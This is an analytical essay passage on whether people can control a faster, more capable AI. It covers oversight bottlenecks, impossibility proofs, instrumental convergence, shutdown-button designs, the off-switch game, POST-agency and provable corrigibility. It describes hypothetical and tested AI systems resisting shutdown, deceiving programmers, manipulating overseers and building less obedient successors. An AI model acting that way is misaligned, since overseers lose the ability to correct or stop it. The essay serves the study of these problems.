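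He gives three arguments that people could not have all this with a superintelligence. The first is that control is adversarial, so people would lose a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable, whatever constraints they started with. The second is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ from people so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be impossible or meaningless. The third is that competition, the pressure to delegate and the chance of AI systems spreading by themselves would undermine whatever controls people built. The second argument is the best test of premise 3 because it assumes the machine is aligned, so any failure of control must come from the gap between it and people.

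Aguirre illustrates the problem with a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a fast-growing company. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, several working weeks pass at the company whenever the chief executive sleeps. The staff can't wait for him, so they develop well-meant bureaucratic ways around him and move decisions into their own hands until the company can run at its natural speed. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found this "quite persuasive".

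Suppose the company works round the clock and, in each hour of its own time, produces one decision that the chief executive ought to see. Eight hours for him are 400 hours at the company, so 400 decisions come up during his working day and another 800 before he returns the next morning. If he clears all 1,200 in his eight hours, he has 24 seconds for each. If he gives each one ten minutes, he gets through 48, and the other 96 per cent either wait or go ahead without him. A year also passes at the company in about a week of his life, so any procedure he designs for it is soon out of date.

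In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Aguirre described the same difficulty from the subordinate's side. He imagined being a thousand times faster than his overseer and wanting to be a good employee. If he were told to invent a fusion reactor, he would soon need to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, and he would have to wait hours or days for an answer. He would probably just pick one. The overseer would get the reactor but lose a decision that most people would want to make themselves, even though the subordinate had not disobeyed.

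The severity of this problem depends heavily on how many times faster the machine is than its overseer. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, which is between the speeds in the first two rows below.

| Machine's speed relative to people | An eight-hour absence, in the machine's time | A ten-minute answer, in the machine's time | Human time between decisions that the machine needs once a quarter |
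|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 17 days | 8 hours | 44 hours |
| 1,000 times | 11 months | 7 days | 2 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 900 years | 19 years | 8 seconds |

The last column helps test the common reply that people need to make only the large decisions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, AI systems will make more and more tactical decisions, much as Waymo's driverless cars already decide how to drive from second to second, while generals will still decide which part of the battlefield a drone should fly to. At 50 times human speed, people would have nearly two days, which is enough for a careful decision. They would have barely enough time at a thousand times human speed and far too little at a million.

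One reader objected that this division of labour assumes a limit on machine intelligence, because a machine might eventually be better at strategy too. That may well happen, but greater skill doesn't automatically bring authority. Elected ministers keep authority over generals who know far more about war. A harder problem is that someone has to sort strategic decisions from details. The machine might refer a reactor's output to the overseer as a strategic choice or handle it as a detail, so an overseer who lets the machine do the sorting also gives it some control over strategy.

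### Limits that work at machine speed

People can control a machine without approving its every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for people to intervene: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping or constraining it. It adds that limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can reduce the load on human supervisors. A limit on permissions that people set in advance can block an action in a millisecond and, like the X-29's flight computer, doesn't have to be clever.

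Two of Aguirre's five requirements, boundaries and emergency shutdown, fit this treatment fairly well. Comprehension does not, and overriding a decision requires someone who can tell it is bad.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents act in new situations or do things that nobody can reverse. An organisation may also keep the authority to shut a system down but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. It would then be afraid to use even a working shutdown button.

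The outside world slows a machine down as well. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes an "explosion in slow motion", in which a new superintelligence would start with roughly the knowledge of its time, and much of what it still had to learn would require physical experiments that take months or years. Waiting for official permission would also slow it proportionally more than it slows people. If a project takes people a year of research and three months of waiting for permits, a machine that is 50 times faster finishes the research in about a week but still waits the three months. The wait grows from a fifth of the project's total time to more than nine-tenths.

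This advantage for the overseer weakens Vinge's picture considerably. But it also gives a fast organisation a reason to get around its slow superior, because when permits take up nine-tenths of the time, skipping them is the most valuable shortcut left. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay that gives its author's own views, makes a similar point about owners, who have a strong incentive to give up control if their involvement only slows the business. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* concedes an exception: its measures cannot stop an agent that gets past the governing institutions before anyone can respond and then immediately uses physical equipment.

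The most direct remedy is to slow the machine. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* lists this among Bostrom's methods as "stunting", which means running the AI on inferior hardware. A machine slowed to human speed would not fit any of the rows above. But it could still have ideas that its overseer fails to follow, and it would lose much of its value to its owner.

### Thirty thousand at once

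Fifty copies working at human speed produce as much to review as one machine working 50 times faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. If each agent made one decision an hour that needed ten minutes of human attention, keeping up would take 15,000 people working eight hours a day.

Presumably most of those agents were doing routine work, and the figure alone is not evidence that anything went wrong. Nor does anyone need to read everything. Auditors of large companies check only a sample, which works well for common faults. If one decision in a thousand is bad, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But sampling works badly for rare, disastrous faults. The 30,000 agents would make 720,000 such decisions a day, so a single catastrophic one would have about a 0.4 per cent chance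 of being among the 3,000 checked.

People would therefore need a way to pick out the decisions that matter, and at this scale only other software could do that. Whether AI systems can do it reliably is a separate question. The number of agents may also become much larger. The introduction to the lectures in Christiano and Wiblin says we might soon have billions of agents that are much faster than the best people and better at almost everything. At the same rate of one decision an hour, every billion agents would need 500 million human reviewers.

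### Governing what nobody understands

An overseer with unlimited time might still fail to understand the machine. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that superintelligences are by definition smarter than people, so people would not understand them and "therefore could not control them". But people control many things they don't understand, so anyone making this argument has to explain why a superintelligence would be different.

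The answer depends partly on how control is defined. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates three human abilities: comprehension, instruction and control. Control here includes the ability to recover a situation when people can no longer understand or instruct the system in the usual ways, and unplugging the system overrides every other instruction. Someone who cannot follow the machine but can still unplug it has control in this sense, but has already lost part of it by Aguirre's definition.

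Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to offer a way to argue the point without relying on a definition. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, published it in 1956. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in, or of different responses it can make. For example, suppose a dial has positions 0 to 5 and should read 0. Every morning something moves it forward by up to five places. A keeper who sees how far it has moved and can turn it back by any amount always returns it to 0.

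Now suppose she can only leave the dial alone or turn it back three places. Her best policy is to leave 0, 1 and 2 alone and turn 3, 4 and 5 back, so the dial still ends at 0, 1 or 2. No policy can do better, because six disturbances divided by two responses leave at least three outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, provided that each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes.

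Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligence can act in vastly more ways than its overseer can respond, so the overseer can't control most of the variety in its behavior. Chin and colleagues use the law more carefully. In their account, anyone in control of something has four things: the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; requisite variety, by which they mean enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of the goals; and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

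Capacity in their sense includes physical strength, how often the controller can intervene, and whether its decision-making uses all the strength it has. They count too little time to react and too little reach as shortages of variety, so the same law applies to speed. An overseer who has a hundred possible responses but can act only once a day has no response available for most of the day.

Their goals are the human ones, however, which changes what the law requires. A town that wants clean water needs enough variety to deal with anything that threatens the water, including an AI system's mistakes, but not to match everything else the system does. In the dial example, if the keeper only cares that the dial reads less than 3, her two responses are enough, even though there are three times as many disturbances.

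*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) uses a thermostat as its example of a machine that reliably returns to its set point through negative feedback. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, and it has no information about the weather, open windows or dinner guests. It doesn't need any, because these affect its task only through the temperature. Owners govern companies in a roughly similar way. A shareholder who knows no chemistry can vote to replace the head of a drug company because its drugs don't sell.

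So being unable to understand a machine does not by itself mean being unable to control it. An off switch is an even plainer counterexample. It brings the machine from nearly any state to the same one, which violates the condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. One response can then cancel any amount of variety, as long as the switch works and somebody uses it in time.

But the thermostat has some advantages that an overseer might lack. It measures what its owner cares about, the heater is strong enough for the weather, and nothing in the house is trying to fool it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* also points out that more complex feedback systems can easily escape the control of even well-trained operators. A superintelligence could affect many things people care about, and people can measure only some of them well. The drug company's shareholder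 relies on sales figures, and on accountants who can tell whether the figures have been falsified. If only the machine knows enough to do the accounts, an overseer watching a few key numbers has no one who can check them.

The argument from understanding therefore survives only in a narrower form, though on balance it is still troubling. An overseer can govern a machine he does not understand if he can observe the outcomes he cares about, independently of the machine, while there is still time to act. How well he can do this probably varies by area. Everyone notices a power cut, but slow damage to a legal system might go unnoticed for years.

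### Proofs of impossibility

Some writers claim the difficulty is theoretical as well as practical. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues that a perfect harm-checker could be used to solve Turing's halting problem. For any program P and any input, one can write a new program that first runs P on that input, sealed off so that P can do no damage, and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so checking it for harm would also determine whether P stops.

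Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the answer is "stops". The answer would be wrong either way, so a perfect halting-checker is impossible, and hence so is a perfect harm-checker.

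Applying this to AI also requires assuming that a superintelligence could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, and people still establish useful facts about the software on it.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger needs exercise. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe, that delegated control leaves the machine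 in charge, and that the two kinds in between give up some control for some safety without guaranteeing either. He also offers the paradox that a machine that has to obey every order cannot obey the order "Disobey!"

The paradox is correct but of little use to an engineer, since a machine could refuse that one order and carry out all the others. The classification is more useful because it shows that "control" covers several relationships and that people often don't want the most literal one, but it falls well short of a proof. A reader of the related post *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* agreed that controlling a superintelligence raises severe problems but complained that the post handled two extreme cases poorly and dismissed everything between them. That criticism seems fair for the four kinds of control too. Most passengers, for example, would be quite content with a car that pulls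 over safely, even though it gives no guarantee.

Yampolskiy supports the analysis with a long collection of other people's warnings, which don't all support the same conclusion. According to one, a designed superintelligence would eventually change its own goal so that it was permanently satisfied, and would then do nothing. That change would put the machine outside human control but also make it harmless.

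Much depends on how complete the control has to be. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* reaches a similar conclusion from five constraints (incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility), but it defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. An overseer needs confidence that the machine will stay within set limits and can be switched off far more than it needs to predict everything the machine does. Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do, but they can be confident that it will make only legal moves, and its owner can switch it off mid-game.

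### Programs built to be checked

The halting argument rules out only a checker that can judge every program, so the standard reply is to let the checker leave some programs undecided. Overseers could then run only the programs it had shown to be safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Engineers can also write programs in a style that makes them easy to check. A general-purpose machine that writes new programs for itself makes this harder, but its makers could design it to run only those that pass the same check.

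Another reply is that every real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could find out whether a program stops by watching for a repeated state. This is true but of almost no practical use, because even a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, puts the first reply into practice. It matters a great deal for premise 3 because a small program can check a proof line by line, even though finding the proof may take genius. A much less capable overseer could therefore accept a proof from a much more capable machine without trusting the machine, so the capability gap does little harm in this one respect.

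Part of Yampolskiy's case still stands, because nobody has such a method for the machines people are building. Developers train today's leading AI systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a verifier has no readable design to start from. One of the best-known successes of formal verification, the 2009 proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. A leading AI model contains many billions of numbers that no human chose individually. Capable machines could make proofs far easier to produce, but the proofs would still only show that a system meets its specification, and nobody has managed to write "does not harm people" in a form that a proof-checker could use.

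A superintelligence that improves itself would also need a new proof for every important change, and its overseers would have to hold back each version until the proof was ready. They would face the same problem as the slow chief executive, although a mechanical checker works far faster than he does.

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre grants that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if people develop formally verified systems with extreme care and expand their capability gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies now build AI.

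## Why a capable machine might resist correction

Unlike a pencil, a machine with goals might oppose its own correction. An overseer quick and well informed enough to manage a passive machine could therefore still lose control of one that resists.

### Why almost any goal might do

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), an early and influential statement of the worry, argues that even a machine with a harmless goal could behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against change. These tendencies don't require a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent out for coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off.

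In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea a general form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some aims would raise a machine's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. These instrumental goals include staying in operation and keeping the same final goal. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but its programmers decide that it should make staples instead. If it lets them change its goal, the world will end up with fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that the machine would have this reason even if it understood that the programmers had meant it to make staples all along.

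This argument applies only to a machine that cares about what happens later, because one that cares only about its current answer loses nothing if people change it afterwards. The machine must also realise that it could be corrected and that correction would alter what it does from then on. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but its planning doesn't cover the possibility that its owner will switch it off. Finally, resistance must look feasible and worth the effort. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify their own goals.

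Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the thesis does not fully support the conclusion people draw from it. A machine may have many goals, and staying switched on might help with one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Nobody can therefore predict resistance without knowing which goals the machine has and how it weighs them. He adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a machine with such goals would have a reason to accept shutdown if its own actions were about to cause one. This second objection matters less to the pencil argument, which requires only a loss of control, not a disaster. The first objection matters a great deal because it makes resistance depend on the goals that training actually produces, rather than on a claim about nearly all goals.

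Mathematical versions of the argument have the same weakness. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that a machine in a new situation would probably avoid shutdown if it was equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. For every goal that favours shutting down, they could construct others that favour carrying on by swapping the rewards. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't make all such goals equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, although plenty of conceivable rules would permit taking it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what most possible goals would favour does little to help predict how a particular machine will behave.

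### Short jobs and long ones

Drexler's 2019 report suggests a way to avoid the problem. People could get most of what they want from AI systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a valve, with fixed resources and a deadline. Once such a system delivers the result, it has no remaining goal to protect. A collection of these systems might be extremely capable without any of them having long-term plans.

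The usual answer is that customers also want machines that can run a project for months without help. To finish a long project, a machine has to keep pursuing its aim through interruptions and find ways around obstacles. Training that rewards finishing will strengthen whatever habits lead to it. An overseer who wants to stop the work is an obstacle to finishing, so the machine could learn to resist the overseer without anyone programming it to.

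This answer is plausible but incomplete. A month-long project is still bounded, and developers can train a machine to treat an order to stop as part of the job. Tests can partly show whether they do this well enough, and some current systems have resisted shutdown in tests. But long projects make Drexler's remedy harder to apply, because they reward the persistence he hoped to leave out.

### What a shutdown button has to do

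Soares and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, asked whether a machine could have a goal that gave it no reason to resist in the first place. They studied the crudest form of correction, an off button, and made five demands:

- The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent the press.
- It does not press the button itself or provoke anyone else into doing so.
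- Any machines it builds, and any later versions of itself, obey the button too.
- Otherwise it gets on with its ordinary work.

The ban on provoking people into pressing the off button is there because a machine that wanted to be off, and couldn't reach the button itself, might do something dreadful to frighten people into pressing it.

The obvious design gives the machine two goals, one for normal running and one for shutting down when its programmers press a button. Suppose its normal work is worth 100 points to it, shutting down on command is worth 60, and the chance of a press is 10 per cent. Its expected score is 96. If it could lose one point of work to deceive its programmers into never pressing the button, it would score 99, so it deceives them. Raising the reward for shutdown to 140 instead gives the machine a reason to get someone to press the button. Only a reward of exactly 100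 removes both incentives, and it stops doing so as soon as the value the machine expects from its normal work changes.

*Utility indifference* is a way of keeping the balance. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could simply take control of the guard or the detonator, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine receives compensation whenever someone presses the button:

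compensation = (value expected if nobody presses) − (value expected from shutting down)

If those values are 100 and 60, the compensation is 40. If the machine's prospects improve to 150, the compensation rises to 90. The machine expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any points to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down properly when someone presses the button.

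### Where indifference fails

The trouble starts when the machine builds something. Suppose it is writing software for a fleet of cranes, and a version that ignores the stop button is slightly cheaper, which raises the value of its work from 100 to 101. If someone presses the button, runaway cranes would make the shutdown worth −1,000, but the compensation would rise to 1,101, so the machine's total would still be 101. It therefore chooses the disobedient cranes to gain one point. Soares and colleagues prove that the machine makes the same choice however small the saving and however terrible the shutdown.

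The other failure is that the machine may arrange its own shutdown to escape bad luck. For example, a machine will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so "the value expected if nobody presses" is 10, and the compensation brings its total to 10 after a press too. The machine therefore builds the arm. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever it was unlucky, so that people would switch it off.

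Soares and colleagues thought that a better treatment of hypothetical situations might fix the second failure, but they found the first harder to fix. The first is also more worrying in light of the pencil argument. An indifferent machine would not fight its overseer, but each time it designed a successor, it would make that successor a little less obedient wherever doing so saved even a small amount of resources.

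Soares and colleagues are also unconvinced by simply penalising deception. The machine would still have a reason to influence its programmers, so it would look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception had missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving the machine the final goal of being switched off. It argues that a machine which worked out how to escape would then shut itself down rather than do harm. It acknowledges that such a machine might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but considers this danger less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

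### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a machine that wants whatever its human overseer wants but is unsure what that is. The machine is considering an action and has three options: take it at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which the action's value is drawn at random and only the human knows it.

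If the human always decides correctly, the machine never does worse by waiting for her decision than by choosing an alternative. She allows the action only when it is good, so her decision always serves the machine's goal. Even a confident machine therefore has no reason to disable the switch. The result changes when the human makes mistakes.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. If the machine acts at once, it expects

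10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Now let it wait for a human who makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q, so the machine expects

10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10(p − q)

Waiting is better than acting only if p − q is greater than 2p − 1, which means that q must be below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is how often the machine would be wrong on its own, it defers only to a human who errs less often than it does. (It could also switch itself off for a value of 0, but when p is above one half it would rather act.)

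| Machine is right | Value of acting at once | Machine defers if human errors are below | The same, if waiting costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 2 | 40% | 35% |
| 90% of the time | 8 | 10% | 5% |
| 95% of the time | 9 | 5% | It never defers |
| 99% of the time | 9.8 | 1% | It never defers |

This states premise 3, about the slower and less capable overseer, more precisely. In the game, the machine has no reason to accept correction once it makes fewer mistakes than the overseer, even though it has no selfish goals. The last column adds the effect of slowness, which the original game leaves out. If waiting wastes even a twentieth of what is at stake, a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time gains nothing by consulting a human who never makes mistakes.

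The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school. The car's makers would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine extremely unsure of itself. Such a machine is easy to correct but produces less of value, and the loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from.

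If the machine's confidence is justified, bypassing the human serves her interests, at least by this measure, even though she loses control. When the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.4. The danger is that p is the machine's own estimate. If it estimates that it is right 99 per cent of the time but is really right only 60 per cent, it still acts, and the human who could have pointed out the error can no longer switch it off. Acting then yields 2, whereas waiting would have yielded 5.5.

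When the stakes are higher, a machine can become more capable before it stops deferring to humans. If a bad action would lose 1,000 instead of 10, even a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time has a slight expected loss from acting on its own, so it will defer to any human who errs less than about half the time. A machine that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will defer only to a human who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time. The human error rate that the machine will accept starts higher than it does at low stakes, but it still falls as the machine improves.

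### When the machine has learned all it can

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a machine overseen by an imperfect human will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. It warns designers against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty alone is not enough. In the paper's worked example, a machine that is right only 60 per cent of the time will still bypass a human whose answers are no better than a coin toss.

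MIRI's objection, called the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a machine unsure of its goal defers to people only because they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it may still be uncertain, but asking again would not reduce the uncertainty. It then has no reason to wait and will act on its best estimate, even if they protest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, a machine might disable the switch, learn more about the goal from them, and only then decide whether to act.

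The estimate could also be wrong in a way that no amount of learning would fix. Soares and colleagues had already described a machine that is tasked with maximising the inner satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are unhappy. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The mistake is in the rule it uses to learn its goal, and it is not uncertain about that rule.

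Thorstad offers a partial answer. An urgent request to shut down is itself evidence that something is badly wrong, so a confident machine ought to become less confident on hearing one. He compares the machine to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Becoming less confident may not be enough, however, to make the machine stop. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that an action is right and hears "stop" from a human who errs 5 per cent of the time. Its confidence should fall to about 84 per cent. It would still carry on if it stood to gain or lose 10 points, but it would stop if being wrong meant losing 1,000.

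The reply works quite well for emergencies, provided the machine recognises what people would count as one, but much less well for ordinary corrections. A machine that disregards ordinary corrections could drift a long way before anybody declares an emergency. The objection therefore seems right that uncertainty cannot be a permanent basis for obedience, though uncertainty could still help while people have much to teach the machine.

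The game also assumes that the machine is already trying to serve human wishes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls getting a machine to do this a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts updates to it. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine chooses at each stage between acting and asking. Its willingness to ask comes from rewards it has learned and does not depend on uncertainty about human wishes. Learning more about those wishes would therefore not stop it from asking, but this habit is only as reliable as the training that produced it.

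### A machine that is neutral about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) looks for a property that would keep even a badly aligned machine from resisting shutdown. He starts from two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one of his own, which show that ordinary agents are rarely indifferent about when they stop. Such indifference is unstable, like a balanced pencil. If a machine values a short run and a long run equally, a tiny improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long one, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

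The theorems assume that the machine can rank any two outcomes, allowing for ties, which people often can't do. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably still be torn if the medical job pays £10 a year more. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he abbreviates as POST. By "no preference" he means that the machine chooses between the two options at random, which an observer can check.

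A paperclip-maker with this property would prefer a one-hour run with 50 paperclips to a one-hour run with 40. It would have no preference between the one-hour run with 40 and a two-hour run with a million. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such a machine behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. It does its work well for however long it runs, and will not give anything up to run for longer. He thinks the property is easier to instil than full alignment because developers would not have to teach the machine what people value.

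The proposal assumes that a machine will keep its incomplete preferences. In theory, someone can exploit an agent with such preferences by offering it a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. A clever machine might fill in the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the machine could instead avoid being exploited by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his proposal only requires that a machine can behave this way and can be trained to do so.

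*Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests of the training method, which rewards a machine less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The experimenters fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them new problems in which they could delay shutdown by sacrificing some performance. Qwen's average probability of delaying shutdown fell from 62 to 30 per cent, and Llama's from 42 to 23 per cent. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, the rate at which it influenced a human overseer to gain time fell from 91 to 47 per cent. The training clearly had an effect on unfamiliar problems, but the remaining rates are too high for an acceptable off switch.

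Like utility indifference, the proposal also gives no guarantee about other machines the first one might create, as its author concedes in a reply to a reader. Exact copies would inherit the first machine's neutrality, and it would not give up anything to build other kinds secretly, so people would have a fair chance of noticing them.

Thorstad objects that the training makes machines less useful. In one example, a machine collects coins on a grid and can press a button that gives it more time. A neutral machine presses it only half the time, however many extra coins the longer run would bring. In the tests, trained game-playing agents scored 11 to 18 per cent higher on usefulness than conventional ones, but the score compares each agent only with the best possible result for the run length it chose, so it doesn't count the coins lost by stopping early. How much this loss matters depends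 on how likely machines are to resist shutdown without the training, and Thorstad thinks people have overestimated that likelihood.

### Proofs that a machine will accept correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) considers environments where a machine can switch itself off, tamper with its own reward, or earn reward by causing disasters. It proves that no single score for the machine to maximise can meet all five demands of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. Nayebi therefore gives the machine five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for skipping approval.

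He proves that, for a single decision, a machine that maximises the weighted total will wait for the human, tell her the truth and leave the switch alone. This holds even when she is imperfect, the case in which the off-switch game's guarantee failed, because waiting itself adds to the total. If training gets the scores slightly wrong, the chance of a violation rises only in proportion to the error.

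A machine that accepts correction can still do harm. To show that people would benefit overall, Nayebi adds the assumption that the human is vigilant, meaning she switches the machine off whenever her information suggests that this would be better. The proof thus addresses the machine's motives but leaves premise 3 largely intact. A machine that waits for approval before every action creates the same queue that defeated Aguirre's slow chief executive, and the approvals are only as reliable as the human's understanding of the proposals.

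Nayebi's guarantee also holds only if the original five scores remain in force. He rules out the runaway cranes by assumption, requiring every machine that the first one creates to inherit the scores. If an attacker rewrites a machine, the halting problem again means that no general method can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave, though it is feasible to check it over a limited number of steps.

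His result for a series of decisions is much weaker than his result for a single decision. As stated, its conditions can all hold only if the machine values each round less than a ninth as much as the round before, which would make it too short-sighted for a long project. If it values each round a tenth as much as the one before, the upper limit on the chance of a violation grows roughly tenfold with every extra round. After ten rounds, the errors in the scores would have to be less than about a billionth of the safety margins for the limit to be useful. The real chance of a violation could be far lower than this limit, but the proof does not establish this.

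## Whether small faults in obedience shrink or grow

Nayebi's limit is a worst case. The faults of an actual machine may grow much more slowly, or shrink, and a simple model shows what that depends on. Let e be the size of a machine's fault, on a scale where 0 is perfect obedience and 1 is a serious breach. Each time developers retrain the machine, or the machine helps to design its successor, the fault changes from e to

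r·e + ε

where r is the factor by which the change multiplies the old fault, and ε is the size of the new fault it introduces. The table starts from a faultless machine and sets ε at 0.01.

| r | Fault after 5 generations | Fault after 20 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.049 | Settles at 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.13 | Settles at 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Grows steadily |
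| 1.05 | 0.055 | 0.33 | Grows ever faster |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 1.9 | Grows ever faster |

When r is below 1, the starting fault hardly matters. If r is 0.8, even a starting fault of 1 falls to about 0.06 in twenty generations. Careful work can only delay the growth of faults when r is above 1. If r is 1.2, making every new fault ten times smaller delays reaching 1.9 by about a dozen generations.

It is hard to tell from the early generations which case applies. After five generations, the rows for 0.95 and 1.05 differ by only 0.01, so distinguishing them would take a very precise test of obedience. Even an r below 1 may not be enough if more capable machines bring larger new faults. With r at 0.8 and ε growing by a tenth each generation, the fault reaches about 0.22 after twenty generations and keeps rising.

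Premise 2 amounts to the claim that r is above 1, but people who argue about it often have different faults in mind. A machine may misunderstand what its overseer wants, pick up a wrong goal of its own, or be wrong about whose wishes count. These three faults need not have the same r.

### The ravine and the balance beam

The best-known argument for an r below 1 is Christiano's 2017 post *Corrigibility*, which shares its title with the paper by Soares and colleagues. In his broad sense of the word, a corrigible machine helps its overseers find out whether they built the right thing, keeps them informed, leaves them in control of their resources and makes sure that later systems do the same. He argues that even a rough model of what its overseers want would include their wish for a better model, so the machine would help them improve it. Christiano contrasts a balance beam, which a series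 of AI systems could fall off at any moment, with a ravine, where they stay at the bottom unless something throws them into a different part of the landscape.

In the model, a ravine means that r is below 1 for small faults but not for large ones, which would make obedience metastable, like the well-balanced stick. For example, r might be 0.8 while the fault is under 0.5 and 1.2 above that. The fault then settles at 0.05 and returns there after any single mishap smaller than about 0.45, but a larger one starts a runaway.

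Christiano's preferred machine acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. It switches off because the overseer wants it off. It doesn't need the finely balanced rewards of utility indifference, and it doesn't need the button press to provide new evidence, as the machine in the off-switch game does. He thinks a machine needs only a crude model of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. He also thinks that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising one that would. If so, a machine clever enough to deceive its overseer is clever enough to predict that the overseer would object, and more capable machines should make fewer such errors.

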